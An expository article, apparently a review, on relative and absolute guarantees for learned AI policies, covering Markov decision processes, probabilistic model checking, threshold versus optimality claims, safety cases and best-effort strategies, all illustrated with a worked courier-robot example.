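# Relative and Absolute Guarantees for Learned AI Policies

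## Policies, requirements and satisfaction probability

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The software that steers a delivery robot is a policy, and so is a program that decides when to repair a road bridge. A learned policy is obtained by training. It is usually a neural network whose numerical weights were set by an algorithm over many practice runs, rather than a rule written by a programmer. Nobody can tell what such a policy will do by glancing at its weights, so engineers and regulators look for guarantees. An absolute guarantee means that the policy meets its requirement with at least a stated probability. A relative guarantee means that the policy does as well as any policy could, or at least no worse than some existing system. A policy with a relative guarantee can still fail most of the time if nothing else would have worked better.

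Relative and absolute guarantees use the same few ideas. Most come from probabilistic model checking, a branch of computer science that develops methods for computing how likely a system is to behave as its designers require.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model of a policy's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action available in each state, the probability of each possible next state. Labels such as "hazard" or "depot" mark the states that matter. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the system got there.

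Baier, Hermanns and Katoen, in *The 10,000 Facets of MDP Model Checking*, trace the Markov decision process (MDP) to a problem that Richard Bellman posed in 1957. A factory machine produces good or defective items and sometimes breaks down, and someone has to decide when to inspect it. Inspections and repairs are actions that person chooses, while breakdowns and defects occur with some probability. Robots can be modeled the same way because a planner chooses the movements, but wheels sometimes slip and sensors sometimes misread.

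Consider a courier robot that must, with probability at least 0.95, reach a depot without entering a hazard zone. At Site A, it can take a bridge, take a tunnel or stay at its starting point.

| Action at the start | Reaches the depot | Enters the hazard zone | Back at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This example is a complete MDP with three states: the start, the depot and the hazard zone. A run ends when the robot reaches the depot or the hazard zone, so the robot chooses an action only at the start.

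### From a policy to a probability

The robot's chance of arriving depends on which actions it takes, and an MDP leaves that choice open. A policy fixes the choice, so each state has exactly one set of probabilities for what comes next. The result is a Markov chain, which Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, call the chain "induced" by the policy. If π(s) is the action that policy π takes in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t, then the induced chain moves from s to t with probability P(s, π(s), t). Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. The satisfaction probability of the policy is the total probability of the runs that meet the requirement.

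This construction uses only the policy's choices, not its inner workings, so almost anything that maps states to actions can serve as the policy. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used language models. Their tool described the current state in a written prompt, turned the model's reply into an action, and repeated this for every state the action could lead to. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. A standard model checker, Storm, then computed the satisfaction probability on the finished chain. Storm analyses the whole chain numerically instead of estimating from simulated runs, so rare failures count in proportion to their probability.

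Checking decisions one at a time is easier than checking whole runs, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that the most mature tools check single decisions. Such a tool might prove that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never picks "forward", even when its sensors are slightly off. But a threshold for the whole run has to be checked against the whole run, because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, and small errors accumulate. If a policy avoids disaster at each step with probability 0.999, independently of the other steps, it avoids disaster over 100 steps with a probability of only about 0.905.

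### Requirements in temporal logic

A requirement is a precise statement of what must or must not happen during a run. Temporal logic is the usual language for it. To the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" it adds a few operators about time:

- *always p*: p is true at every moment of the run;
- *eventually p*: p is true at some moment of the run;
- *p until q*: q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

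The operators can be combined. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never be in the conference room during a meeting, and visit the break room at least once. The first requirement uses *always eventually*, which means that at every moment another visit is still to come.

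A probability threshold completes the requirement. For the courier one could write a pure safety requirement,

P ≥ 0.95 [ always not hazard ],

or a reach-avoid requirement,

P ≥ 0.95 [ not hazard until depot ].

A courier robot that waits at the start forever satisfies the safety requirement with probability 1 and the reach-avoid requirement with probability 0. The courier's task is the reach-avoid one, and anyone who specified only the safety requirement would have to accept a robot that never delivers a parcel.

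Reach-avoid requirements are common in robotics. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) specifies one by its target states, unsafe states, possible initial states and a probability threshold. The probability of reaching the target safely must meet the threshold from every initial state, not just on average. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot on slippery floors must get from one room to another without hitting a wall. It succeeds with probability at least 0.88 from anywhere near the centre of the first room.

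A precise requirement can still be incomplete. An *until* requirement places no condition on what happens after the target is reached. Gross (2026) gives an example in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. Six neural-network policies for a simulated taxi all completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked the unchanged networks on three jobs, four again succeeded with probability 1, but the other two completed the third job with probability 0. Those two were faulty only in states after the second job, which the original requirement did not cover.

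Most learned policies of this kind are trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible on average. Designers can try to train the requirement into the policy by penalizing collisions, but Gross points out that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound such as 0.99. Training therefore doesn't provide the policy's satisfaction probability, which someone has to calculate afterwards.

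### The best policy at Site A

In the courier example, a robot that takes the bridge finishes in one step and satisfies the requirement with probability 0.6, while a robot that always waits satisfies it with probability 0.

The tunnel needs a little more care, because one attempt in five puts the robot back where it began. Let x be the satisfaction probability of a robot that takes the tunnel every time. Its first attempt reaches the depot with probability 0.5. With probability 0.2 it is back at the start, in the same state as before, so its chance from there is x again. Hence

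x = 0.5 + 0.2x, so 0.8x = 0.5 and x = 0.625.

Adding the probabilities of success at the first attempt (0.5), the second (0.2 × 0.5), the third (0.2² × 0.5) and so on gives the same answer, 0.625. The robot ends in the hazard zone with the remaining probability, 0.375.

The tunnel is less likely than the bridge to succeed on a single attempt, but more likely to succeed overall because some of its failures allow another try. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a similar example. A "risky" procedure succeeds half the time and otherwise fails for good. A "safe" procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1, and otherwise allows another try. Repeating the safe procedure raises its probability of success to 0.75.

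Policies may remember what has already happened and may choose at random, but neither ability can raise the courier's best probability of reaching the depot. As Forejt and colleagues note, when the aim is to reach a target, there is always a policy with neither memory nor randomness that achieves the best possible probability. (Entering the hazard zone ends the courier's run, so "reach the depot safely" and "reach the depot" are the same aim.) Site A allows just three such policies: always bridge, always tunnel and always wait. They succeed with probabilities 0.6, 0.625 and 0, so the best possible probability is 0.625. A courier that tries the tunnel once and switches to the bridge if it finds itself back at the start, for example, succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, which is better than always taking the bridge but worse than always taking the tunnel.

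This number is the optimum, the highest satisfaction probability that any allowed policy can reach in the model. It depends on Site A and not on how anyone trains the robot, so more data or a larger network will not raise the courier's satisfaction probability to 0.95 there.

In the field's test problems, the highest achievable satisfaction probability is often well below 1. In Frozen Lake, a standard example, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes and moves in its intended direction only about a third of the time. The best possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.822. Gross had language models write the weights of six small networks for this task, and all six achieved that probability, so each fails to reach the goal in about 18% of runs.

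At Site B, a guarded crossing raises the optimum to 0.99, and the courier's learned policy reaches 0.97. An optimal policy would fail a third as often, but the learned policy still clears the threshold of 0.95. Such shortfalls are to be expected when training on a sizeable problem. In *COOL-MC* (2026), Gross trained a policy to schedule maintenance for three road bridges on a shared budget, and found that the policy had a 3.5% probability of violating the safety requirement over twenty years, against a theoretical minimum of 0%.

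The maintenance figures depend on bridge decay rates that Gross made up. All satisfaction probabilities rely on a model's assumptions to some degree. They are exact for the model, but only as accurate about the world as the model is. For example, Lutz and colleagues calculate that the warehouse robot's guarantee drops from 0.88 to 0.70 if something unidentified turns up in a room that the robot is not even meant to cross, and nobody knows how the robot would behave there.

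### Safety cases

Even a correct satisfaction probability does not by itself show that a robot is safe to use. Someone has to connect the number to the requirement, the requirement to the harm that people care about, and the model to the actual site. A safety case documents these connections in a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, and a safety case should accompany a system from early development until its retirement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted the term for AI systems and ties each case to a particular context of training or deployment.

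*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results or a proof. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, often through smaller claims.

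For the courier at Site B, the top claim might be that the robot is acceptably safe for parcel runs there. Three smaller claims would have to hold it up:

- reaching the depot without entering the hazard zone, with probability at least 0.95, is good enough for the people who work at the site;
- the MDP describes the site accurately;
- in that MDP, the learned policy's satisfaction probability is at least 0.95.

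A model checker's result of 0.97 is strong evidence that the policy meets the 0.95 threshold in the MDP, but it is no evidence that the MDP is accurate or that 0.95 is the right threshold. Logs of real crossings would provide evidence about the MDP's accuracy. The choice of 0.95 needs to be justified by an analysis of who could get hurt and how badly. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its own projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), asks for evidence that the system meets its safety requirements and, separately, for evidence that they are the right requirements.

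Suppose the operator at Site A also writes a safety case. The robot there always takes the tunnel, and the operator attaches a correct proof that no policy, learned or hand-written, has a higher satisfaction probability in the MDP. Even under this optimal policy, the robot enters the hazard zone in three runs out of eight.

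## Threshold claims and optimality claims

The operator's proof at Site A compares the robot's policy with every other policy. Anyone who works near the hazard zone would rather know how often the robot ends up in it. Some notation helps separate these two questions.

Let V(π) be the satisfaction probability of a policy π, and let V* be the optimum. For chosen numbers p, ε and c between 0 and 1, the claims are:

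- V(π) ≥ p, a threshold claim;
- V(π) = V*, an optimality claim;
- V(π) ≥ V* − ε, an optimality claim with an additive margin;
- V(π) ≥ c · V*, an optimality claim with a multiplicative margin.

A threshold claim compares the policy's value with a chosen number, while an optimality claim compares it with the optimal value V*, which depends on the environment. An optimality claim can be true even if nobody knows V*. A baseline claim has the same form as an optimality claim, but uses the value of an existing policy π₀ in place of the optimum: V(π) ≥ V(π₀).

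The optimality claim is true of the robot that always takes the tunnel at Site A, but the threshold claim for p = 0.95 is false. A robot that always takes the bridge comes within 0.025 of the optimum, or 96% of it. The learned policy at Site B comes within 0.02 of the optimum there, or 98% of it.

The optimum also depends on which policies are allowed. Suppose the courier at Site A has to arrive within two moves. Without memory or randomness, its best chance of success is 0.6, either by taking the bridge or by trying the tunnel up to twice (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). If it can count its moves, it can use the mixed plan from before, tunnel first and then bridge, and succeed with probability 0.62. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that step limits generally call for policies with memory. The bridge robot is therefore optimal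 among policies without memory or randomness, but not among all policies, so a complete optimality claim has to specify the set of policies being compared. A threshold claim doesn't, because it concerns only one policy.

### Every policy, some policy or this policy

A formula such as P ≥ 0.95 [ not hazard until depot ] is unambiguous on a Markov chain, which has one probability to compare with 0.95. An MDP has a probability for each policy, and under the standard reading the formula is true only if every policy meets the threshold. PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), the temporal logic the notation comes from, defines it this way. *The P operator*, a page in the manual of the widely used model checker PRISM, gives the same definition.

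This reading suits the field's first problems. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe early work on algorithms in which several processes run in parallel and use random choices to break ties. In the MDPs for these algorithms, the choices of action represented the order in which the processes ran. No designer controls that order, so a guarantee had to hold for every possible order. In models of computer security, an attacker may make the choices. Forejt and colleagues accordingly call a policy an "adversary".

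A courier robot's designers control its choices, so they want one good policy and don't mind that bad ones exist. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) distinguishes verification, which checks that all policies satisfy a formula, from strategy synthesis, which finds one that does. Neither task determines whether a particular trained robot meets the threshold. To find out, an engineer has to check the Markov chain that the robot's own policy induces.

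Suppose the operator at Site A settles for 0.61 instead of 0.95, and the robot always takes the bridge.

| Question | Query | Result at Site A |
|---|---|---|
| Does every policy reach 0.61? | P ≥ 0.61 on the MDP | No; always waiting gives 0 |
| Does some policy reach 0.61? | not P < 0.61 on the MDP | Yes; the tunnel gives 0.625 |
| Does this robot reach 0.61? | P ≥ 0.61 on the induced chain | No; the bridge gives 0.6 |
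| What is the highest probability? | Pmax=? on the MDP | 0.625 |

Checking the formula against the MDP returns "false", which means only that some policy falls short, such as one where the robot never moves. An engineer might wrongly conclude from this that 0.61 is out of reach at Site A. Checking whether some policy satisfies the formula returns "true" because of the tunnel, and an engineer might wrongly take this as grounds to approve the bridge robot. Reporting 0.625 as that robot's own satisfaction probability would be the same mistake.

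The "not" in the table needs care. Forejt and colleagues explain that this logic expresses "some policy reaches p" by denying that every policy stays below p. Denying that every policy reaches p is a different and much weaker statement. At Site B, if the robot is free to wait there too, P ≥ 0.95 and P < 0.95 are both false on the MDP, because the waiting robot is a counterexample to the first and the guarded crossing is a counterexample to the second. On the chain induced by the learned policy, P ≥ 0.95 is true.

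The model checker determines whether every policy reaches p by computing the minimum value over policies, and whether some policy does by computing the maximum. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that people therefore often compute the optimal value, along with a policy that achieves it, without fixing a bound p. This is convenient, but it drops the only requirement in the query that a policy could fail, so Pmax=? returns a number and an optimal policy whether the number is 0.99 or 0.01.

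A threshold claim guarantees little if the threshold is low. In Kwiatkowska and Parker's example, a robot on a small grid must stay out of a hazard forever and keep returning to a goal. The highest probability it can achieve of doing both is 0.1. They ask for a probability above 0.05, so the synthesis succeeds, and the resulting policy is optimal and meets its threshold but fails nine times out of ten.

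Sometimes the model gives only a range for a probability. The PRISM user then chooses whether to minimize or maximize, first over policies and then over the values in the range. Pmaxmin=? returns the highest probability that a policy can achieve when the values are as unfavorable as possible, and Pmaxmax=? returns the highest when they are as favorable as possible. Suppose one attempt at the tunnel succeeds with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and still leads back to the start with probability 0.2. At worst, repeated attempts succeed with probability 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625, so the bridge is better and Pmaxmin is 0.6. At best, they succeed with probability 0.55/0.8 = 0.6875, so the tunnel is better and Pmaxmax is 0.6875. The optimal policy therefore depends on where in the range the tunnel's probability lies, but the verdict on the 0.95 threshold does not, because both results are below it.

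Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, study quantile queries, in which the user fixes a probability and asks for the smallest budget, such as time or energy, that lets the system reach it. One of their examples is the initial energy a computing platform needs to finish all its tasks with probability above 0.98, even in the worst case. As with ordinary thresholds, they distinguish queries about all policies from queries about some policy. At Site A, some policy reaches the depot with probability 0.6 in one move, 0.62 within two moves and 0.624 within three. If the required probability is 0.95, the smallest budget is infinite because no number of moves is enough.

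### Four combinations

A policy can be optimal or not, and it can meet the threshold or not. With the threshold back at 0.95, all four combinations occur across the two sites.

| | Meets 0.95 | Falls short of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Best policy at Site B (0.99) | Always tunnel at Site A (0.625) |
| Not optimal | Learned policy at Site B (0.97) | Always bridge at Site A (0.6) |

The feasibility of the threshold connects the rows to the columns. A threshold is feasible if at least one allowed policy can meet it, that is, if p ≤ V*. An optimal policy meets every feasible threshold, so if it fails to meet one, that threshold is infeasible, and the operator has to change the site, change the task or keep the robot out.

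A suboptimal policy can miss a threshold because it was poorly trained or because no policy could meet the threshold at that site. The bridge robot misses the 0.95 threshold at a site where every robot would. A robot at Site B with a satisfaction probability of 0.90 also misses it, but better training could fix that. Both robots are suboptimal and below 0.95, so telling the two cases apart requires V*, the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve at each site. This is probably the best practical reason to compute V* even where the safety case rests on a threshold.

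The learned policy at Site B is the opposite case. Someone who insisted on optimality would reject it and accept the tunnel robot at Site A, even though that robot goes wrong more than twelve times as often.

### From an optimality claim to a threshold claim

An optimality claim can support a threshold claim if it comes with one more fact, a lower bound on the optimum. Suppose that V(π) ≥ V* − ε and that V* ≥ q. Subtracting ε from both sides of the second inequality gives V* − ε ≥ q − ε, and therefore

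V(π) ≥ q − ε.

With a multiplicative margin the same reasoning gives V(π) ≥ c · q.

At Site B, the learned policy is within 0.02 of the optimum. If the engineers can show that the optimum is at least 0.99, the rule gives 0.97, and the robot passes. If they can only show that it is at least 0.96, the rule gives 0.94, which is below the required 0.95, even though the robot is just as good. With this margin, they need q to be at least 0.97 to pass.

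Without q, even perfect optimality does not guarantee any threshold above zero. For any p above zero, a site could have a single action, which leads to the depot with probability p/2 and otherwise to the hazard zone. The only policy at this site is optimal, but it misses the threshold p.

Less artificial cases exist too. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler et al., 2025) presents a method for checking properties that compare probabilities with each other, rather than with a fixed number as ordinary formulas do. One such property is that any two policies reach the target with probabilities within ε of each other. When this holds, even the worst policy is within ε of the optimum. If every policy at some site had a success probability between 0.01 and 0.03, every robot there could correctly be proved near-optimal with ε = 0.02.

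Any allowed policy that reaches q establishes q as a lower bound on the optimal value V*, because the optimum cannot be lower than what an allowed policy achieves. Similarly, a baseline claim that the new robot is no worse than the old one implies that the new robot reaches 0.96 if the old one does. In both cases, the absolute information comes from a threshold claim about another policy. Alternatively, one can calculate V* directly, ideally with a certificate that others can check.

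The two halves of the argument must concern the same model, the same requirement and the same set of policies. With the two-move deadline at Site A, for example, the bridge robot is optimal among policies without memory or randomness, but the robot that achieves 0.62 uses memory to count its moves. Combining these facts would lead to the false conclusion that the bridge robot achieves 0.62, when it achieves only 0.6.

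A high threshold claim implies a fairly good optimality claim without any extra fact, although an optimality claim alone implies no useful threshold claim. Since V* cannot exceed 1, a policy with V(π) ≥ p is always within 1 − p of the optimum. At any site, a robot that reaches 0.95 is within 0.05 of the best possible robot, even if nobody has worked out what the best possible robot would do.

### Successes and failures

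Another problem with a multiplicative margin is that it measures successes. The bridge robot achieves 96% of the optimum but still enters the hazard zone in 40% of its runs.

The problem is less obvious, and arguably worse, when the optimum is high. If a robot's satisfaction probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, it loses only about 1% of its successes but fails twice as often. If the optimum is 0.999, a policy that achieves 99% of it fails in about 11 runs per thousand, compared with one for an optimal policy, so a seemingly strict margin allows about eleven times as many failures.

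One might try to repair this by counting failures instead:

| | Successes compared with the optimal policy | Failures compared with the optimal policy | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bridge, Site A | 96% | 1.07 times as many | 0.40 |
| Learned policy, Site B | 98% | 3 times as many | 0.03 |

The two robots look about equally good when we compare each one's success rate with the optimal policy's as a ratio. The same ratio for failure rates makes the bridge robot look far better, because the optimal policy at Site A fails so often that a few more failures barely change the ratio. Yet the bridge robot fails thirteen times as often as the other. The failure ratio does detect the doubling from 0.01 to 0.02, but neither ratio measures how dangerous a robot is.

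In medical statistics, the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps discussed this problem in the 1958 paper "Shall we count the living or the dead?", and Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) returned to it in a paper with the same title. The usual risk ratio divides the probability of a bad outcome with treatment by its probability without treatment. The survival ratio does the same with the probability of avoiding the bad outcome. If treatment raises the risk from 1% to 2%, the risk ratio is 2 and the survival ratio is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99.

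Both ratios describe the same data correctly, but they give different predictions when applied to a new group. For patients whose risk without treatment is 10%, the risk ratio predicts a risk of 20% with treatment, while the survival ratio predicts 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 11%. Which prediction is right depends on how the treatment causes harm. Sheps preferred the survival ratio for treatments that increase a risk. Huitfeldt and colleagues show that this ratio stays the same from group to group if, among other things, the treatment triggers the outcome in a fixed share of people, independently of any other causes. A software update that makes a robot's motor cut out in 1% of runs, wherever it is driving, would fit this condition. An update that makes the robot spend twice as long near every hazard might come closer to doubling its failures.

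Doctors don't usually rely on the ratio alone. According to *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022), a commentary on Sheps's work, two standard guides to medical evidence, the Cochrane Handbook and the GRADE guidelines, instruct clinicians to combine the relative risk with the patient's own baseline risk to estimate that patient's risk under treatment. The baseline risk plays the same role for the doctor as q does for the engineer.

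### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

An optimality claim is still informative, though about something other than safety. The probability that a policy fails splits into two parts:

1 − V(π) = (1 − V*) + (V* − V(π)).

Even the best allowed policy would fail with probability 1 − V*. The remaining failure probability, V* − V(π), is due to π's own choices. These two parts are 0.375 and 0.025 for the bridge robot at Site A, and 0.01 and 0.02 for the learned policy at Site B. Better choices would prevent two thirds of the learned policy's failures, but only one sixteenth of the bridge robot's.

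If a policy is optimal, the avoidable part of its failure probability is zero, because no other choice of actions would have lowered that probability within the model. If the policy is within ε of the optimum, the avoidable part is at most ε. Knowing this can help someone decide whether to pay for another round of training, or help an investigator judge whether the robot's choices were at fault.

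The split is about probabilities, not particular runs. The bridge might have been fine on the day the robot took the tunnel and drove into the hazard zone, but the tunnel was still the better choice given what the model contains.

The model contains only the actions that someone put into it. At Site A, a robot that has to choose between a bridge, a tunnel and standing still cannot avoid three failures in eight, but a site manager with the money to build a guarded crossing may be able to prevent them.

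## Why the best achievable probability can be low, and what best effort then means

A guarded crossing like the one at Site B would raise the optimum at Site A from 0.625 to 0.99 by giving the robot one more action to choose from. An extra action can never lower the optimum, because a policy doesn't have to use it. But the best achievable probability can be low for reasons other than a missing action, and building a crossing is not always the cheapest remedy.

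### What holds the optimum down

Chance is the obvious reason the best achievable probability can be low. In the tunnel, three attempts in ten end in the hazard zone. Suppose the operator installs barriers that turn some of these failures into returns to the start, while half of all attempts still succeed. If h is the remaining probability that an attempt ends in the hazard zone, a robot that keeps trying succeeds with probability 0.5/(0.5 + h). Without barriers, h is 0.3 and the robot succeeds with probability 0.625. If the barriers lower h to about 0.026, that probability rises to 0.95, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

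Missing information can have the same effect on the best achievable probability as chance. Suppose the bridge fails only when it is icy, which happens on 40% of days, and the robot cannot detect ice. Its probability of success on the bridge is still 0.6, and the optimum is still 0.625. With an ice sensor, it could take the bridge on clear days and the tunnel on icy ones, and succeed with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.85. If the ice also always melted eventually, the robot could wait until the bridge was clear and succeed with probability 1. An optimality proof for the robot without a sensor therefore shows only that it does as well as any other robot that cannot detect ice.

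A requirement can also be too strict for any policy to meet. Site B's optimum is 0.99 per delivery. If the requirement covers several independent deliveries in a row, the best policy completes five with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and six with probability of about 0.941. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore feasible for five deliveries but not for six. The learned policy, which completes each delivery with probability 0.97, falls below that threshold with only two deliveries.

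Finally, a narrower set of allowed policies can lower the optimum, as the two-move deadline did. If a site rule closes the tunnel at Site A, the best remaining policy takes the bridge, and the bridge robot becomes optimal with a success probability of 0.6. Ruling out randomness is a less visible restriction. It made no difference to the courier when all the probabilities were known, but it can lower the optimum when they are not. Suppose exactly one of two bridges is icy and nobody knows which. A robot that always takes the same bridge may always be taking the icy one, so its guaranteed probability of success is 0. A robot that tosses a coin to choose gets across with probability 0.5 whichever bridge is icy. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) note in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in models with uncertain probabilities, policies without randomness do not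 always reach the best guaranteed value.

| Change at Site A | Optimum | A policy that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | Always tunnel |
| Barriers cut the tunnel's hazard probability to 0.02 | 0.96 | Always tunnel |
| Guarded crossing | 0.99 | Always the crossing |
| Ice sensor | 0.85 | Bridge if clear, otherwise tunnel |
| Two deliveries in a row | 0.39 | Always tunnel |
| Only avoid the hazard | 1 | Always wait |
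| Only the bridge allowed | 0.6 | Always bridge |

The barriers, the crossing and the sensor change what happens to parcels and people. The last three rows change only the question.

### Cheap ways to make a claim true

An optimality claim gets easier to satisfy as the class of allowed policies shrinks. In a class with one member, that member is optimal. An operator can therefore certify the bridge robot as optimal by leaving the tunnel out of the model, perhaps unintentionally. The omission doesn't make a threshold claim easier to satisfy, since the bridge robot still succeeds with probability 0.6.

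A threshold claim gets easier to satisfy as the requirement weakens. If every run that meets one requirement also meets a second, any policy meets the second with at least the same probability. If "reach the depot without entering the hazard zone" is weakened to "never enter the hazard zone", the 0.95 claim becomes true of a robot that never moves. The same change can make an optimality claim false. The robot that always takes the tunnel is optimal for the original requirement, but it avoids the hazard less often than a robot that waits.

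A requirement of the form "if A, then B" can be weak because a system may be able to satisfy it by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Likewise, a courier that must reach the depot "if the battery lasts" could meet its requirement in every run by driving in circles until the battery is flat.

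Assumptions are still useful for finding out what a site would need. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann that takes a guarantee no system can enforce and computes an assumption under which some system can. For the courier, the assumption might be "the bridge is never icy". The operator then has to make that true, or show that it already is, before the guarantee is of any use at the site.

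### Waiting and not deploying

Allowing the courier to wait does not change its original optimum, because waiting forever scores 0. Under the reach-avoid requirement, a robot that stays at the start scores no better than one that drives into the hazard zone, although the two outcomes are very different for a person who works near that zone.

If the model contains only the bridge and the tunnel, an operator could truthfully write that no allowed policy enters the hazard zone less often than the tunnel robot's. If the model also includes waiting, this claim is false, even though the robot behaves the same way in both cases and has the same 0.375 probability of ending in the hazard.

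A waiting action can also make a safety threshold feasible. Suppose the operator first limits the probability of entering the hazard to 0.05 and then asks for as many deliveries as possible. Without a waiting action, no policy meets the limit. With one, the best policy chooses at random at the start of each run, trying the tunnel with probability 2/15, repeatedly if necessary, and otherwise waiting forever. It enters the hazard with probability 0.05 and delivers with probability 0.083. If the robot may not choose at random, the only policy within the limit is to wait forever. In both cases, the robot delivers too rarely within the limit to be suitable for Site A.

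Modelers do not always include an action that lets the agent stand still. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, require the agent to have at least one action in every state, and suggest adding a "do nothing" action where it has none. A state where the agent can take a bridge or a tunnel meets this requirement even if the agent cannot stand still there.

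Not deploying the robot is also different from deploying one that waits. The operator, not the robot, makes that choice, and its consequences depend on what happens to the parcels. If a person carries them over the same bridge, that person faces the danger instead. A model meant to inform a deployment decision should therefore include not deploying as an option, with its own outcomes and risks.

### Doing one's best without probabilities

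So far the probabilities have been known, or at least well defined. Sometimes nobody can supply them, for example when the outcome depends on another person's decision. Reactive synthesis, the branch of computer science that constructs controllers automatically from logical requirements, handles this case by treating everything outside the controller as a second player. This player, called the environment, may do anything the model allows. A strategy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far.

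Suppose a robot has to get into a building with a left and a right door. A caretaker may keep either one locked. The robot can try one door once, or stay where it is.

| Doors unlocked | Try left | Try right | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Left only | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Right only | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Each row is one possible behavior of the environment. For a strategy σ, let W(σ) be the set of behaviors against which it succeeds. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds wherever the other does, and strictly dominates it if it also succeeds somewhere the other fails. The standard definitions, which De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, set side by side, then come to this:

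- a winning strategy succeeds against every behavior, so W(σ) contains all of them;
- a dominant strategy dominates every other strategy, so W(σ) contains W(σ′) for every σ′;
- a best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates, so no W(σ′) contains all of W(σ) and something more.

Game theorists call a best-effort strategy admissible.

When all four rows are possible, the robot has no winning strategy, because both doors may be locked. It also has no dominant strategy, because either door may be the only one open. Trying left and trying right are both best-effort strategies, but staying put is not, because trying either door strictly dominates it.

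If the right door is always locked, only the first two rows remain. Trying left is dominant, because it succeeds whenever any strategy would, but it is still not winning. If the caretaker always leaves the left door open, only the second and fourth rows remain, and trying left is winning. Trying right is then no longer best-effort, although it succeeds when both doors are open.

A winning strategy's set contains every other strategy's set, so a winning strategy is dominant. No set strictly contains a dominant strategy's set, so a dominant strategy is best-effort. If a winning strategy exists, it strictly dominates every strategy that sometimes fails, so the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. Similarly, if a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones.

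A winning strategy gives an absolute guarantee, because it never fails within the model. A dominant or best-effort strategy gives a relative guarantee. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022) explains that a dominant strategy may violate the requirement whenever no other strategy would have met it. The paper's motivation comes from distributed systems, where a single process often has no winning strategy because it depends on the other processes.

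### Losing states

Classical synthesis produces a strategy only when a winning one exists. In *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, Faella (2008) asked what a controller should do in a state from which it cannot force a win. The classical definition treats all strategies there as equally good, including doing nothing. Faella objected that the opponent in such a game is often a modeling device rather than an enemy. For an operating system's scheduler, for example, the opponent is the set of programs it has to schedule. Models also tend to give the opponent more options than it really has. A controller that keeps trying may therefore succeed from a state that is lost in theory.

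Faella proved that a strategy is admissible exactly when it wins from every point in its runs where a win can be forced, and keeps a chance of winning wherever the opponent's help could still make a win possible. Later authors accordingly classify the history of a run as winning if the controller can force success from there, pending if success is possible but cannot be forced, and losing if success has become impossible.

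Suppose the robot at the two doors may try as often as it likes, and the caretaker may lock and unlock them at any time. While both doors are locked, the history is pending. If the caretaker wedges one open for good, the history becomes winning, and a best-effort robot has to go through. If the robot rolls down a ramp that it cannot climb again, the history is losing, and nothing the robot does can change the outcome. A best-effort robot stays off the ramp as long as it might still get through a door.

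One could instead assume that the opponent acts at random and maximize the probability of success, as in an MDP. Faella showed that this can give a different answer. Suppose a robot can use an open door or a revolving door that jams half the time but can be tried again. If the jams are random, the robot gets through either door with probability 1, so both choices are optimal. But only the open door is a winning choice, because an opponent could jam the revolving door every time.

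The reverse problem, which is more serious for anyone who knows the probabilities, is that best effort does not depend on how likely each behavior is. If the left door is unlocked on 99 days out of 100 and the right door on one, trying either door is best-effort. At Site A, always taking the bridge and always taking the tunnel are both best-effort, and always taking the bridge would still be best-effort if it succeeded once in a thousand crossings. A best-effort strategy can therefore be far from both the optimum and any useful threshold.

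### What finding a best-effort strategy establishes

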